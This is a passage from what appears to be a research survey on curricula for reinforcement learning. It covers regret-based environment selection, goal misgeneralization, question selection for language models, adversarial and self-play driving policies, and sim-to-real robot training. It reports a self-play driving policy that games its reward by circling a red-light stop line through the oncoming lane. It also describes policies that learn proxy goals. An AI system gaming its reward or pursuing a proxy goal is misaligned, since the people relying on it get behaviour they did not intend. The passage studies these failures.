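The score also needs a clear success or failure, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments. When chance decides the outcome, the success rate can stay near one half however long the policy trains. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* suggests also measuring how fast the success rate changes, since a game of pure chance would show no progress.

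### Better estimates of regret

If the fault lies in the substitutes, a better estimate might recover what regret promises in theory. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a second source of error to positive value loss. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and compute:

estimated regret = positive value loss + α · average prediction error

A policy can lose return because it misjudges where its actions lead, and the critic's errors don't fully measure this. TRACED also gives priority to environments where training helps the policy in other environments. After the policy trains on an environment, TRACED records how much the estimated regret of the replayed environments falls, and adds this "co-learnability" to the environment's score.

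After the same number of updates, TRACED's average solve rate on twelve test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, though training took about 6% longer. But prediction errors also stay high when the outcome is random, so the estimate might favour noisy environments over useful ones.

Mead and colleagues studied mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, so the policy must first fetch a key. Most random mazes with a key and a door can be solved without using either. The two usual substitutes for regret, positive value loss and MaxMC, tend to miss the few that can't. Positive value loss is high when the policy's return is higher than predicted, but in a hard maze the return is mostly lower. MaxMC stays low until the policy has done well in that maze at least once.

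Their own score, maximised negative advantage, measures missed opportunities within an episode. It is the highest return that seemed within reach at any point, minus an estimate of what the policy went on to get. If the policy walks up to the goal, where the critic estimates a return of 0.8, and then wanders off and earns nothing, the difference is up to 0.8. An overoptimistic critic could give an unsolvable maze a high score, so the method assigns zero to any maze that the policy has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore misses solvable mazes in which the policy always fails.

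With the new score, PLR became the best of the existing methods on key mazes, while sampling for learnability did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome of an episode gives too little information when a task has several stages. Their generator, DEGen, did even better than PLR, particularly in mazes of 17×17 and 21×21 tiles. It builds each part of the maze only when the policy first sees it, so it can learn which of its choices the policy struggled with. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

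A third method drops regret altogether. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, make a trial update to the policy after an episode in a new environment, and score the environment by how far the network's parameters move:

score = (length of the parameter change)² / step size

For a small step along the true gradient, this approximately equals the improvement in return. But a real update uses a few noisy episodes, so a large change can also be due to chance.

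On twelve hand-designed mazes, PACE averaged 96.4% over the middle half of its results, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the best alternative. On Craftax, a complex survival game, the corresponding scores were 0.694 and 0.618, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Yuan and colleagues did not compare PACE with learnability, so these results don't show which of the two selects better environments.

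Even with more accurate scores, the guarantees for regret hold only if training reaches an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) changed the objective so they could prove that their algorithm converges in the zero-sum case. The algorithm beat earlier methods in two of three test environments.

### When worst-case regret cannot fall any further

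A regret-based curriculum can stop improving the policy even when regret is calculated exactly and training converges. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze whose goal is in either the left or the right arm, with nothing to show which. The policy earns 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average. A policy that always chose the correct arm would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both versions of the maze, and training cannot reduce it.

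Suppose the teacher can also build ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so the teacher keeps choosing T-mazes. The policy may never learn to solve an ordinary maze, yet it satisfies the minimax regret criterion because its largest regret is as small as possible.

Learnability does not avoid this trap. A policy that guesses succeeds half the time in either T-maze, which gives the maximum score of 0.25.

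Beukman and colleagues' refinement solves the problem in stages:

1. Find a policy with the smallest possible largest regret, and note which environments the teacher uses.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur in those environments.
3. Minimize the largest regret in the remaining environments by changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until every environment has been covered.

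Each round provably keeps the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret among the remaining environments. In the example, the policy first learns to guess in T-mazes. The teacher then has to leave T-mazes out, and the policy learns to solve ordinary mazes.

Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this procedure by running robust PLR several times with separate stores of environments. One test was a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The answer is visible in some environments and hidden in others, where the stakes are ten times higher. The regret of a guess is about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed to learn to pull the correct lever even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi learned to do this every time, and guessed as well as robust PLR when the answer was hidden.

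In a walking task, the teacher could replace normal walking with an impossible guessing game. The table shows average returns on normal walking across ten training runs.

| Simulated robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause the failure, and note that it has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. If one policy can do well in every environment, the largest regret can fall to zero and training doesn't stall. Inaccurate estimates of regret may also have hidden the problem by letting other environments into the training set, so it could become more common as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires determining whether a given sequence of observations could have occurred in an earlier environment, which is hard outside small simulations.

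### Can regret prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal?

The strongest reason to prefer regret is how it treats rare cases. In goal misgeneralization, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy, a goal that coincided with the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

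The theory compares two training objectives, one of which is average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of the average return. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. When the share of mazes that distinguish the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the error that training tolerates, some nearly optimal policy pursues the proxy after deployment. The theorem shows that training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does.

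Minimax regret rules out the corner policy, because its regret can be close to 1 in the revealing mazes, however rare they are. If the policy can see the whole environment, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return for any mix of environments it may face later. The guarantee covers only environments that the teacher can produce, and it depends on the reward correctly favouring the true goal in the rare cases too.

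The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing environments from 0.001% to 10%:

- In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. Domain randomization learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of training mazes were revealing. Robust PLR and ACCEL learned the right goal at 1%, and some versions did so at lower shares.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. Here domain randomization needed only about 1%.
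- In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are usually scarce, so it makes sense to collect them all. In the revealing environments there are ten keys and only three chests, and collecting every key wastes time. Domain randomization again needed about 10%.

The researchers ran both regret-based methods with two estimates of regret. One subtracted the policy's recent average return from the highest return seen so far in that environment. The other replaced that highest return with the true maximum, which the researchers could calculate for these small worlds. With the true maximum, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only one training environment in 100,000 was revealing.

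With the ordinary regret estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the world of keys and chests. When chests are scarce, policies rarely get high returns by chance, so the highest return seen so far was well below the highest possible, and the estimate was too low for the revealing environments. ACCEL's edits then filled the store with more environments of the wrong kind.

Unlike PLR, ACCEL could learn the right goal even if the generator never produced a revealing environment, as long as ACCEL's random edits could create one.

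Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability. Selecting mazes by learnability might help if the mouse sometimes finds the cheese by accident. But if the mouse runs straight to the corner and never reaches the cheese, the mazes that reveal this behavior have a success rate of zero and therefore a learnability of zero, so the curriculum would leave them out.

### Choosing problems for language models

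Researchers have since used learnability to train language models to solve mathematical problems. The model is the policy, each question is an environment, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same question. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

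They also give a mathematical reason to prefer intermediate success rates. For several of these algorithms, and under some assumptions about how gradients and rewards relate:

squared length of the policy gradient ≤ constant · p(1−p)

A small training step improves the expected reward roughly in proportion to the left-hand side, so questions with low learnability can bring little improvement. This also suggests why PACE, which scores environments by the size of the policy update, should often favour similar environments.

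LILO draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. The table compares LILO with the same algorithms trained on unselected questions. The speed-up is the number of training steps an algorithm took to reach its best accuracy on unselected questions, divided by the number it took to match that accuracy with LILO.

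| Algorithm and questions | Ordinary accuracy | With LILO | Speed-up in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO, GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO, mixed collection | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The extra attempts lengthened a PPO step from about 220 seconds to 280, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps is only about a twofold saving in time. Eight attempts also give only a rough estimate of how often the model solves a question. A question that it solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of eight failures, and would then count as useless.

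These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and selection barely improved a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Selection also did not change the gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy reached nearly 95% on the training questions but stayed below 60% on the test questions.

Other developers use related rules. According to Foster and colleagues, DAPO leaves out questions that the model always or never answers correctly, while Kimi k1.5 samples questions in proportion to 1−p, where p is the model's success rate. Kimi's rule gives the most weight to questions the model never solves, including any whose recorded answer is wrong. *Frontier Learning* (2026) likewise trains reasoning models on problems at the edge of their ability.

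### Environments written as programs

All these scores can select only from the environments a generator produces. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes DiCode, which uses a language model to write new environments as programs for the game Craftax. The language model receives a description of an earlier environment, chosen partly by learnability, along with the policy's success rates. It then writes a variation, such as one with a better-equipped player or fewer resources nearby.

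DiCode's policies averaged a return of 48.55 in the normal game. The next best result, 41.59, came from ordinary training without a curriculum, so neither PLR nor sampling for learnability helped here. Those two methods could only choose between terrains, whereas DiCode could also change the rules and starting conditions. DiCode's policies defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of episodes, while policies trained with the other methods never defeated either.

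When DiCode picked the earlier environment at random instead of by learnability, the average return dropped only to 46.44, but success against the two enemies fell below 1%. When the language model could set only the goal, the return dropped to 42.82. Most of the gain in average return therefore came from letting the language model reshape the game, while selecting by learnability mattered most for the hardest skills.

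## Does training on generated dangerous scenarios make driving policies safer?

For a driving policy, an environment is a scenario, which consists of a road, the other road users and their movements. Recorded scenarios are plentiful, but very few are dangerous. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, or one in about 21,000 hours at an average of 40 km/h. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the public datasets together hold tens of thousands of hours, so they might contain one or two such crashes. Near-crashes are more common, but a policy that trains on recordings still spends almost all its time in uneventful traffic.

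Policies that learn by copying recorded drivers are also never trained on the situations that their own mistakes lead to. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a scene in which the car in front brakes to a stop. A policy trained by copying failed to slow down and steer around the car because its training data had too few such moments. A policy trained through interaction in simulation did both.

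Reinforcement learning in a simulator lets a policy learn from its own mistakes. Researchers try to make those mistakes more instructive by altering recorded scenarios so that another vehicle endangers the policy's car.

### Three ways to generate a near-crash

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, sort the existing generators into three groups:

- Some optimize another vehicle's path directly, adjusting it until it leads to a collision with the policy's car. This takes little computation and keeps the motion physically possible.
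- Some train the other vehicle by reinforcement learning and reward it for causing collisions. It can discover a wider range of attacks, including ones that respond to what the policy does.
- Some sample from a generative model, such as a diffusion model, that has learned what traffic looks like. The designer steers it towards scenes where an accident is more likely. These scenes are the most realistic and the easiest to control.

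All three usually maximize collisions, so they can produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when a car shoots out of a blind spot and hits the policy's car from behind. Like the mazes with no path to the goal, these scenarios teach the policy nothing useful, and they may make it too cautious in normal traffic.

### CAT: regenerating the attack as the policy learns

A fixed collection of dangerous scenarios loses its value once the policy has learned to handle them. Closed-loop Adversarial Training, which Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT*, introduced with colleagues, therefore keeps generating new ones against the current policy. It works as follows:

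1. Take a recorded scenario and choose a vehicle that interacts with the policy's car.
2. Use a motion-forecasting model, trained on ordinary traffic, to propose possible paths for that vehicle.
3. Score every path with the formula below.
4. Replace the recorded path with the one that scores highest, and train the policy in the new scenario.

score = P(other vehicle's path) × P(policy's path, given that path) × P(collision, given both paths)

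The first factor keeps the attack plausible. Suppose the forecasting model gives a violent swerve a probability of 0.001 and a late cut-in a probability of 0.05. The swerve always hits the policy's car, so it scores 0.001. The cut-in hits it 60% of the time and scores 0.03, so CAT chooses the cut-in. Once the policy has learned to brake for cut-ins, the cut-in's score falls and CAT may choose a different path.

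Zhang and Li's team tested CAT in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, on recorded scenarios that the policy had not trained on. CAT made driving safer in both ordinary replays and adversarial versions of these scenarios. Mei and colleagues later measured the effect on 98 test scenarios. A policy trained on unaltered recordings crashed in 18.7% of normal test scenarios and 40.3% of adversarial ones. Training with CAT lowered these rates to 16.0% and 35.8%.

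### AlignADV: dangerous scenarios with a way out

Mei and colleagues' own method, AlignADV, changes both the scenarios that the generator produces and the order in which the policy meets them. The generator still tries to make the current policy fail, but under a constraint:

highest return that any policy could get in the scenario ≥ a safety threshold

A scenario counts as solvable if a hand-written expert driver avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. The expert is used because testing every possible policy is impossible. It is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes if a collision is about to happen from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear.

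This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert steers along its lane, so it may fail in a scenario where swerving would have worked. It also knows the future, so it may brake for a danger that an ordinary driver could not have seen in time.

The forecasting model is then retrained on the expert's results. For each recording, the model proposes 32 paths for the adversarial vehicle, and the expert drives against each one. In each preference pair, a path the expert survived is preferred to one it did not survive. If the expert survives all 32, the recording supplies no pairs. If it survives none, the preferred path is the one on which it got clearly further before failing.

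Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method first developed for language models, trains the generator on these pairs by minimizing

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( G(w) / G₀(w) ) − log( G(l) / G₀(l) ) ] )

G(w) and G(l) are the probabilities that the generator gives to the preferred and rejected paths, G₀ is the generator before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred path becomes more likely than it was under G₀ and the rejected path becomes less likely. The constant β sets how far the generator may move from G₀.

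The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, and the share of solvable ones rose from 96.05% to 99.87%. The scenarios remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed its motion) of 0.58 seconds before and after. The variety of paths also hardly changed. The solvability percentages match 32 paths for each of the study's 480 recordings, so the check probably included recordings that the generator had trained on.

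Only 4% of the original paths were unsolvable, but the share is probably much higher among the paths CAT picks, because it picks the most dangerous one from each set.

### Predicting where the policy will fail

AlignADV also tries to give the policy scenarios that suit its current ability. Driving through every stored scenario to measure success would take too much simulation, and results from earlier in training may be out of date. A separate network therefore predicts the policy's chance of success, using several kinds of input:

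- A "behavioural fingerprint", which is the policy's steering and acceleration in 149 fixed traffic situations. Some are typical and others are close to a collision.
- The actions that the current policy would take at 20 moments remembered from an earlier drive through the same scenario.
- Estimates of how good those actions are, from the policy's own critics and from the critics of two other policies that have already finished training.

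The network learns from drives by policies saved at different stages of training and is then kept fixed. It predicted success or failure correctly in 72.9% of cases. Among the 10% of failure predictions it was most confident about, 88.5% were correct. The corresponding figures for the best simple rule, which used the lowest critic estimate, were 65.4% and 79.6%.

Mei and colleagues' ablations suggest that the fingerprint is not essential to the predictor, although they describe it that way. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and accuracy on the most confident predictions of failure by 1.1. The predictor relies mostly on the sequence of critic estimates, whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 3.2 points.

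Each scenario then gets a sampling weight of 1 − p, where p is the predicted chance of success. This weight is the predicted failure rate, not the learnability score p(1−p), although the paper's title calls the method learnability-guided. Impossible scenarios would therefore get high weights, so the method depends on the generator to exclude them.

The method updates these weights every 25,000 steps. It also raises the chance of generating a new attack from 0% at the start of training to 90% at the halfway point, so the policy first learns to drive in ordinary traffic.

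### What AlignADV achieved

Each policy trained for up to one million steps on 382 recorded scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table gives results on the 98 test scenarios. Route completion is the average share of the route that the policy finished, which matters because a policy can avoid many crashes by hardly moving. "Steps" is the number of training steps the policy needed before it crashed in fewer than 16% of normal scenarios.

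| Training scenarios and how they were chosen | Crashes, normal | Route completion, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completion, adversarial | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% | never |
| CAT, random choice | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, random choice | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% | 692,842 |
| Solvable attacks, by fixed difficulty | 14.7% | 74.5% | 35.5% | 66.2% | 876,497 |
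| Solvable attacks, by past results | 14.9% | 77.1% | 35.0% | 69.2% | 913,249 |
| AlignADV (solvable attacks, by predicted ability) | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% | 564,274 |

Policies trained with AlignADV crashed about a quarter less often than those trained with CAT in normal traffic and an eighth less often in adversarial traffic. Route completion also rose in both settings, so the drop in crashes did not come from overly cautious driving.

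In the ablations, making the generator's attacks solvable lowered the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points in normal traffic and 2.5 in adversarial traffic. Adding a curriculum that chose scenarios by the policy's predicted ability lowered it by a further 3.0 and 1.9 points. The other two selection methods were no better than random selection in normal traffic and worse in adversarial traffic, so a curriculum helped only when it was matched to the policy's current ability.

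Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The standard deviation for solvable attacks with random choice was 2.6 points in normal traffic, more than twice the gain over CAT. It was 3.5 points for the full method in adversarial traffic. With 98 test scenarios, the whole difference between CAT and AlignADV is about four crashes per test.

The reported 40.6% reduction in training steps, from 950,002 to 564,274, depends heavily on the chosen crash-rate threshold of 16%, which CAT only just met with a final rate of 15.95%. For the target of 75% route completion, the reduction was 32.1%. Neither figure includes the simulation needed beforehand to retrain the generator, train the predictor and prepare the two extra policies.

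Training on generated dangerous scenarios made these policies safer than training on recordings alone, but they still drove very poorly. Even the best policy crashed in about one of every nine normal scenarios, each lasting nine seconds.

### Self-play without a crash-seeking generator

The rival approach is self-play, in which a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself. GIGAFLOW, built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, trains without recorded traffic, scripted dangers or an adversary. It places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight synthetic maps and gives each a destination. One neural network controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

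Dangerous situations arise because the road users have different reward weights. Each one's reward combines reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights, with weights drawn at random. As a result, some drive carefully, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each driver observes only its own weights, so it has to learn to handle unpredictable behaviour from the others.

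As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes routine. GIGAFLOW then discards up to 80% of it, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than the critic predicted. This resembles Prioritized Level Replay, but it selects single moments instead of whole environments.

The scale of training makes up for much of the simplicity. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Many skills appeared late in training. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, the cars avoided one another after a billion steps but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion steps, all of them got through reliably.

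Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three established benchmarks without further training, and it beat the best earlier specialist on each. In nuPlan, which is based on recorded city driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, it had 187 in 44,097. The researchers examined every collision and judged that none of the 15 and only five of the 187 were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Many of the others happened in scenarios that began with two road users already overlapping. These were the developers' own judgements, but even counting every collision, the policy crashed in only 0.4% of Waymax scenarios.

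Reproducing this has proved difficult. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with at most 630 years of driving. On three sets of routes in CARLA, another driving simulator, their policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. Their better network collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW, but lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules, leaving the route or getting stuck. Because self-play trains a policy to maximize its reward, the policy can also learn to exploit loopholes in that reward. In some cases, this network avoided the penalty for a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

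OpenGigaflow is a more successful reproduction, from the car-parts maker Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that their policies match GIGAFLOW's benchmark performance after training only on CARLA's maps. They released the simulator, training code and trained policies, and adapted the training to run on one graphics processor instead of eight.

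Policies trained only against copies of themselves may also develop habits that human drivers don't expect, which *SPACeR* (2025) calls one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. A little human data can help, at least when there are few training maps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained by pure self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 29.9% of tests against replayed human traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 18.0%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 24.0%. Using more maps had a much larger effect, with a rate of 4.1% for policies trained on 10,000 maps and no human data.

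### Which approach works better?

No published experiment compares CAT or AlignADV with GIGAFLOW or OpenGigaflow on the same scenarios. Mei and colleagues did not include a self-play policy among their baselines, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test theirs against a crash-seeking generator. The crash rates come from very different experiments:

| | AlignADV | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| Training roads | 382 recorded scenarios | 8 synthetic maps, randomly altered |
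| Amount of training | 1 million steps, about 28 hours of driving | about 9,500 years of driving |
| Test scenarios | 98 Waymo recordings in MetaDrive | 1,118 in nuPlan, 44,097 in Waymax, and CARLA routes |
| Other vehicles in the test | Recorded or adversarial paths | Mostly rule-based drivers that react |
| Scenarios with a collision | 11.8% normal, 31.4% adversarial | 1.3% in nuPlan, 0.4% in Waymax |

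GIGAFLOW had about three million times as much driving experience, so its far lower rates do not show that self-play is the better method. Its test traffic was also more forgiving, because a rule-based driver will usually brake for a slow car ahead, while a vehicle on a fixed path may run into it.

A fair test would be relatively easy to run because AlignADV's scenarios and many of GIGAFLOW's come from the same Waymo dataset. Researchers could test OpenGigaflow's released policies on AlignADV's adversarial scenarios. They could also add a solvable adversary to large-scale self-play and check whether it still reduces crashes after thousands of years of simulated driving.

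*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes asymmetric self-play, in which a teacher learns to create scenarios that are difficult for a student policy but still solvable. In the paper's experiments, policies trained on these scenarios had fewer collisions than policies trained on adversarial scenarios or on real recordings alone. This is some evidence against generating crash scenarios without requiring that they be solvable, and Mei and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

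### Do simulated crash rates predict safety on the road?

Scenarios for training and for testing have different purposes. A training scenario is worth using if the policy learns from it, however rarely it would occur in real traffic. A test that is supposed to predict crashes has to take frequency into account:

crashes per km = sum over all situations of (how often the situation occurs per km × chance that the policy crashes in it)

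AlignADV's adversarial crash rate is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often a policy would crash on the road, because the generator chooses paths for the danger they pose. Suppose a policy crashes in 31% of dangerous cut-ins. It would crash from this cause about once in 32,000 km if it met a dangerous cut-in every 10,000 km, but about once in 3.2 million km if it met one every million km.

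The way a test scores driving can also mislead. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains that early tests measured the distance between a planned path and the one a recorded human driver took. By that measure, staying in the lane at a different speed can count as a bigger error than swerving off the road. Newer tests simulate what would happen and score safety, comfort and progress, but they define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all.

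Wang (2026) reports in *DriveZero* that a policy trained by reinforcement learning in worlds built from driving logs averaged 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenarios. On all three sets, the policy scored higher than a replay of what the human driver had done. Those drivers presumably got through nearly all the scenes without a crash, so the higher score is weak evidence that the policy would have fewer accidents.

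Driving policies can fail even when moved from one simulator to another. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training randomly varied how strongly the simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, a form of domain randomization. A real car adds further differences, including sensor errors. GIGAFLOW's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator.

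In simulation, GIGAFLOW's policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, nearly four times the human distance between police-reported crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in traffic where every driver was a copy of the same policy, set to prioritize safety, and where the simulated cars responded more predictably than in training. They say the policy must be transferred to real vehicles before anyone can make claims about how well it works in the physical world.

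## What has this training achieved on physical robots?

Since 2019, researchers have moved many policies from simulation to robot hands and walking robots, though GIGAFLOW's policy has not yet driven a real car. Running a policy on a physical robot exposes it to errors that nobody designed, such as motors that respond late, parts that wear, and friction that differs from the simulator's value. Trials are slow, so most results come from 10 or 20 attempts.

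### Automatic domain randomization and the Rubik's Cube

In domain randomization, a designer who sets the ranges too narrow leaves the policy unprepared, and one who sets them too wide can make the task too hard to learn. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a project at OpenAI, let the policy's progress set the ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomization (ADR), starts from a single environment calibrated to the real robot:

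1. Pick one parameter, such as the size of the cube, and set it to the upper or lower limit of its current range.
2. Draw all the other parameters from their ranges, run the policy, and record how many goals it reaches.
3. After enough runs at that limit, average the results. Move the limit outwards if the average is above a high threshold, and inwards if it is below a low one.
4. Repeat while the policy trains.

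By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. ADR is a curriculum without a trained adversary; random neural networks added further disturbances.

Standard software computed the moves to solve the cube, and the policy only had to carry them out with one hand. The 43-step test sequence consisted of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

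| Training | Average steps completed | Completed half the sequence | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The long training run covered roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

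Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. None of these conditions had occurred in training, but the policy still managed several turns and flips of the cube under each one. The researchers did not count successes in these tests.

The policy's memory probably helped. In simulated trials, the average time for a flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 seconds as the policy gained experience of its environment. When the researchers changed the physics partway through, the time rose sharply and then fell again. Memory helps in the same way in Grand-Clément's coin-toss example.

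A closer comparison used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, and two policies with the same network and about 14 days of training each. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The ADR policy averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. Simulated performance therefore did not predict which policy would transfer better.

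This comparison favours ADR somewhat, because the team had tuned the hand-chosen ranges to an earlier version of its equipment. ADR's ranges were also at least 1.6 times as wide on average, by the paper's measure, so the advantage could come from wider ranges rather than widening them gradually. To separate the two, Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had reached at different stages. Policies trained on wider fixed ranges learned more slowly, and all of them learned much more slowly than the policy trained with ADR. They ran this experiment only in simulation.

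### Terrain curricula for walking robots

Curricula for walking robots usually control the difficulty of the terrain. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated hills, steps and stairs. They measured how easily the policy could cross each terrain by the share of time steps in which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m/s. They designed the curriculum to keep this share between 0.5 and 0.9.

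The algorithm finds such terrains by keeping a list of settings, such as step heights. It regularly redraws the list, favouring settings whose terrain fell within the target band, and randomly shifts some to neighbouring values. As the policy improves, the measurements for easy settings rise above the band and those settings drop out. These measurements come from the training runs, so the curriculum needs no extra simulation.

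The policy used no camera and sensed only the robot's joints and body movement. It was trained only on rigid ground, yet the real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. It never failed in a forest where an earlier controller often did. It also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its own weight, although the simulator had never included such a load. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground exploration competition for robots, the policy controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

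The curriculum's contribution to this result is uncertain. In simulation, policies trained on uniformly random terrain had significantly lower success rates than those trained with the curriculum, because much of the terrain was still too hard for them. But Lee and colleagues also used a teacher policy, which mattered at least as much. They first trained the teacher with exact information about the terrain, then trained the final policy to imitate it. Without the teacher, a policy of the same type could neither walk on a slope nor climb a step.

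### Recent legged and humanoid robots

Terrain curricula are now routine. *PRIOR* (2026) combines one with domain randomization to train a walking humanoid, and *DAMP* (2026) uses the average terrain level reached in training as its measure of robustness. DAMP's "adversarial motion priors" come from a network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from reference motions, which rewards the policy for moving naturally, so "adversarial" does not refer to attacks here.

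*TransCurriculum* (2026) varies speed commands, terrain and physics together. Its policy ran a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, at 4.1 m/s on carpet and succeeded in 90% of trials. The success rate was 100% on tile at a lower speed, 80% on cement, 70% on grass and 60% on pebbles, all without further training. The policy therefore transfers to a physical robot, though less well on loose ground. These success rates don't measure how much the curriculum contributed to the transfer.

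Two other projects removed the curriculum to measure its effect. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), removing it cut the training reward by 34%, more than removing domain randomization did. But training reward is a poor guide to robustness. A policy trained without randomization faces easier conditions, so it can earn a high reward in the simulator and still fall on a real floor.

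*Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a curriculum, much like ADR, that widens the range of starting conditions by 10% whenever the policy succeeds 90% of the time. The curriculum's main benefit was smoother movement. Training on the full ranges from the start could also raise the success rate, but the robot's arms then moved far more jerkily in unfamiliar conditions.

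The clearest hardware result for an adversary comes from Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*. Their adversary can falsify a Unitree G1 humanoid's sensor readings and alter its motor commands and torques. At each step it also decides whether to attack at all:

adversary's reward = instability of the robot − λ · (1 if it attacks, 0 if not)

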